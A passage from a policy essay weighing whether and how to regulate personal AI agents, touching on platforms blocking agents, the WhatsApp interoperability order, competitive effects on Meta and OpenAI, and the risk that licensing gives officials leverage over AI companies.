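The remedies can also conflict. An advocate needs to read every app to connect them, so Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents. Signal's screenshot block protects people by denying that access. If a law forced every app to admit agents, an employer's assistant might benefit as much as one loyal to the user. Letting each user decide app by app would avoid this on that user's own phone, but the organiser would still depend on the choices of everyone who received the message.

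### The case against regulating early

Personal agents have been on sale for only a few months, and it is hard to write good rules while the products and market leaders are changing this fast. The agents may prove too unreliable or expensive for most people, or websites may block them, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. People may also prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient and the company has a strong security team. A rule that made such agents worse would then harm those people now to prevent a danger that might never occur.

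Meta's complaint about free access raises a different problem, which is that a company has less reason to build and maintain an interface if a regulator can make it carry competitors at no charge. The beneficiaries in this case include small start-ups but also OpenAI, whose chatbot has the most visitors, so an order meant to prevent Meta's dominance could contribute to OpenAI's.

The argument for acting early is that waiting can do much more harm than intervening by mistake. A channel with network effects is easy to keep going and hard to revive, and the same may be true of competition between assistants. The WhatsApp order is a fairly cautious early intervention, because it restored terms that Meta had used until a few months earlier, required no new technology and will expire. A law that prescribed how every agent must work would be much harder to justify on current evidence.

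Regulation can also give officials power over the companies they regulate. Fujimori's government influenced Peru's media through advertising contracts, tax relief and court cases as well as cash, and in Besley and Prat's model any such means of influence lowers τ, the cost of buying silence. The power to grant or withdraw an AI company's licence is another such means. A fixed rule requiring every large messaging service to connect to others on published terms leaves officials with much less to offer in exchange for a favour.
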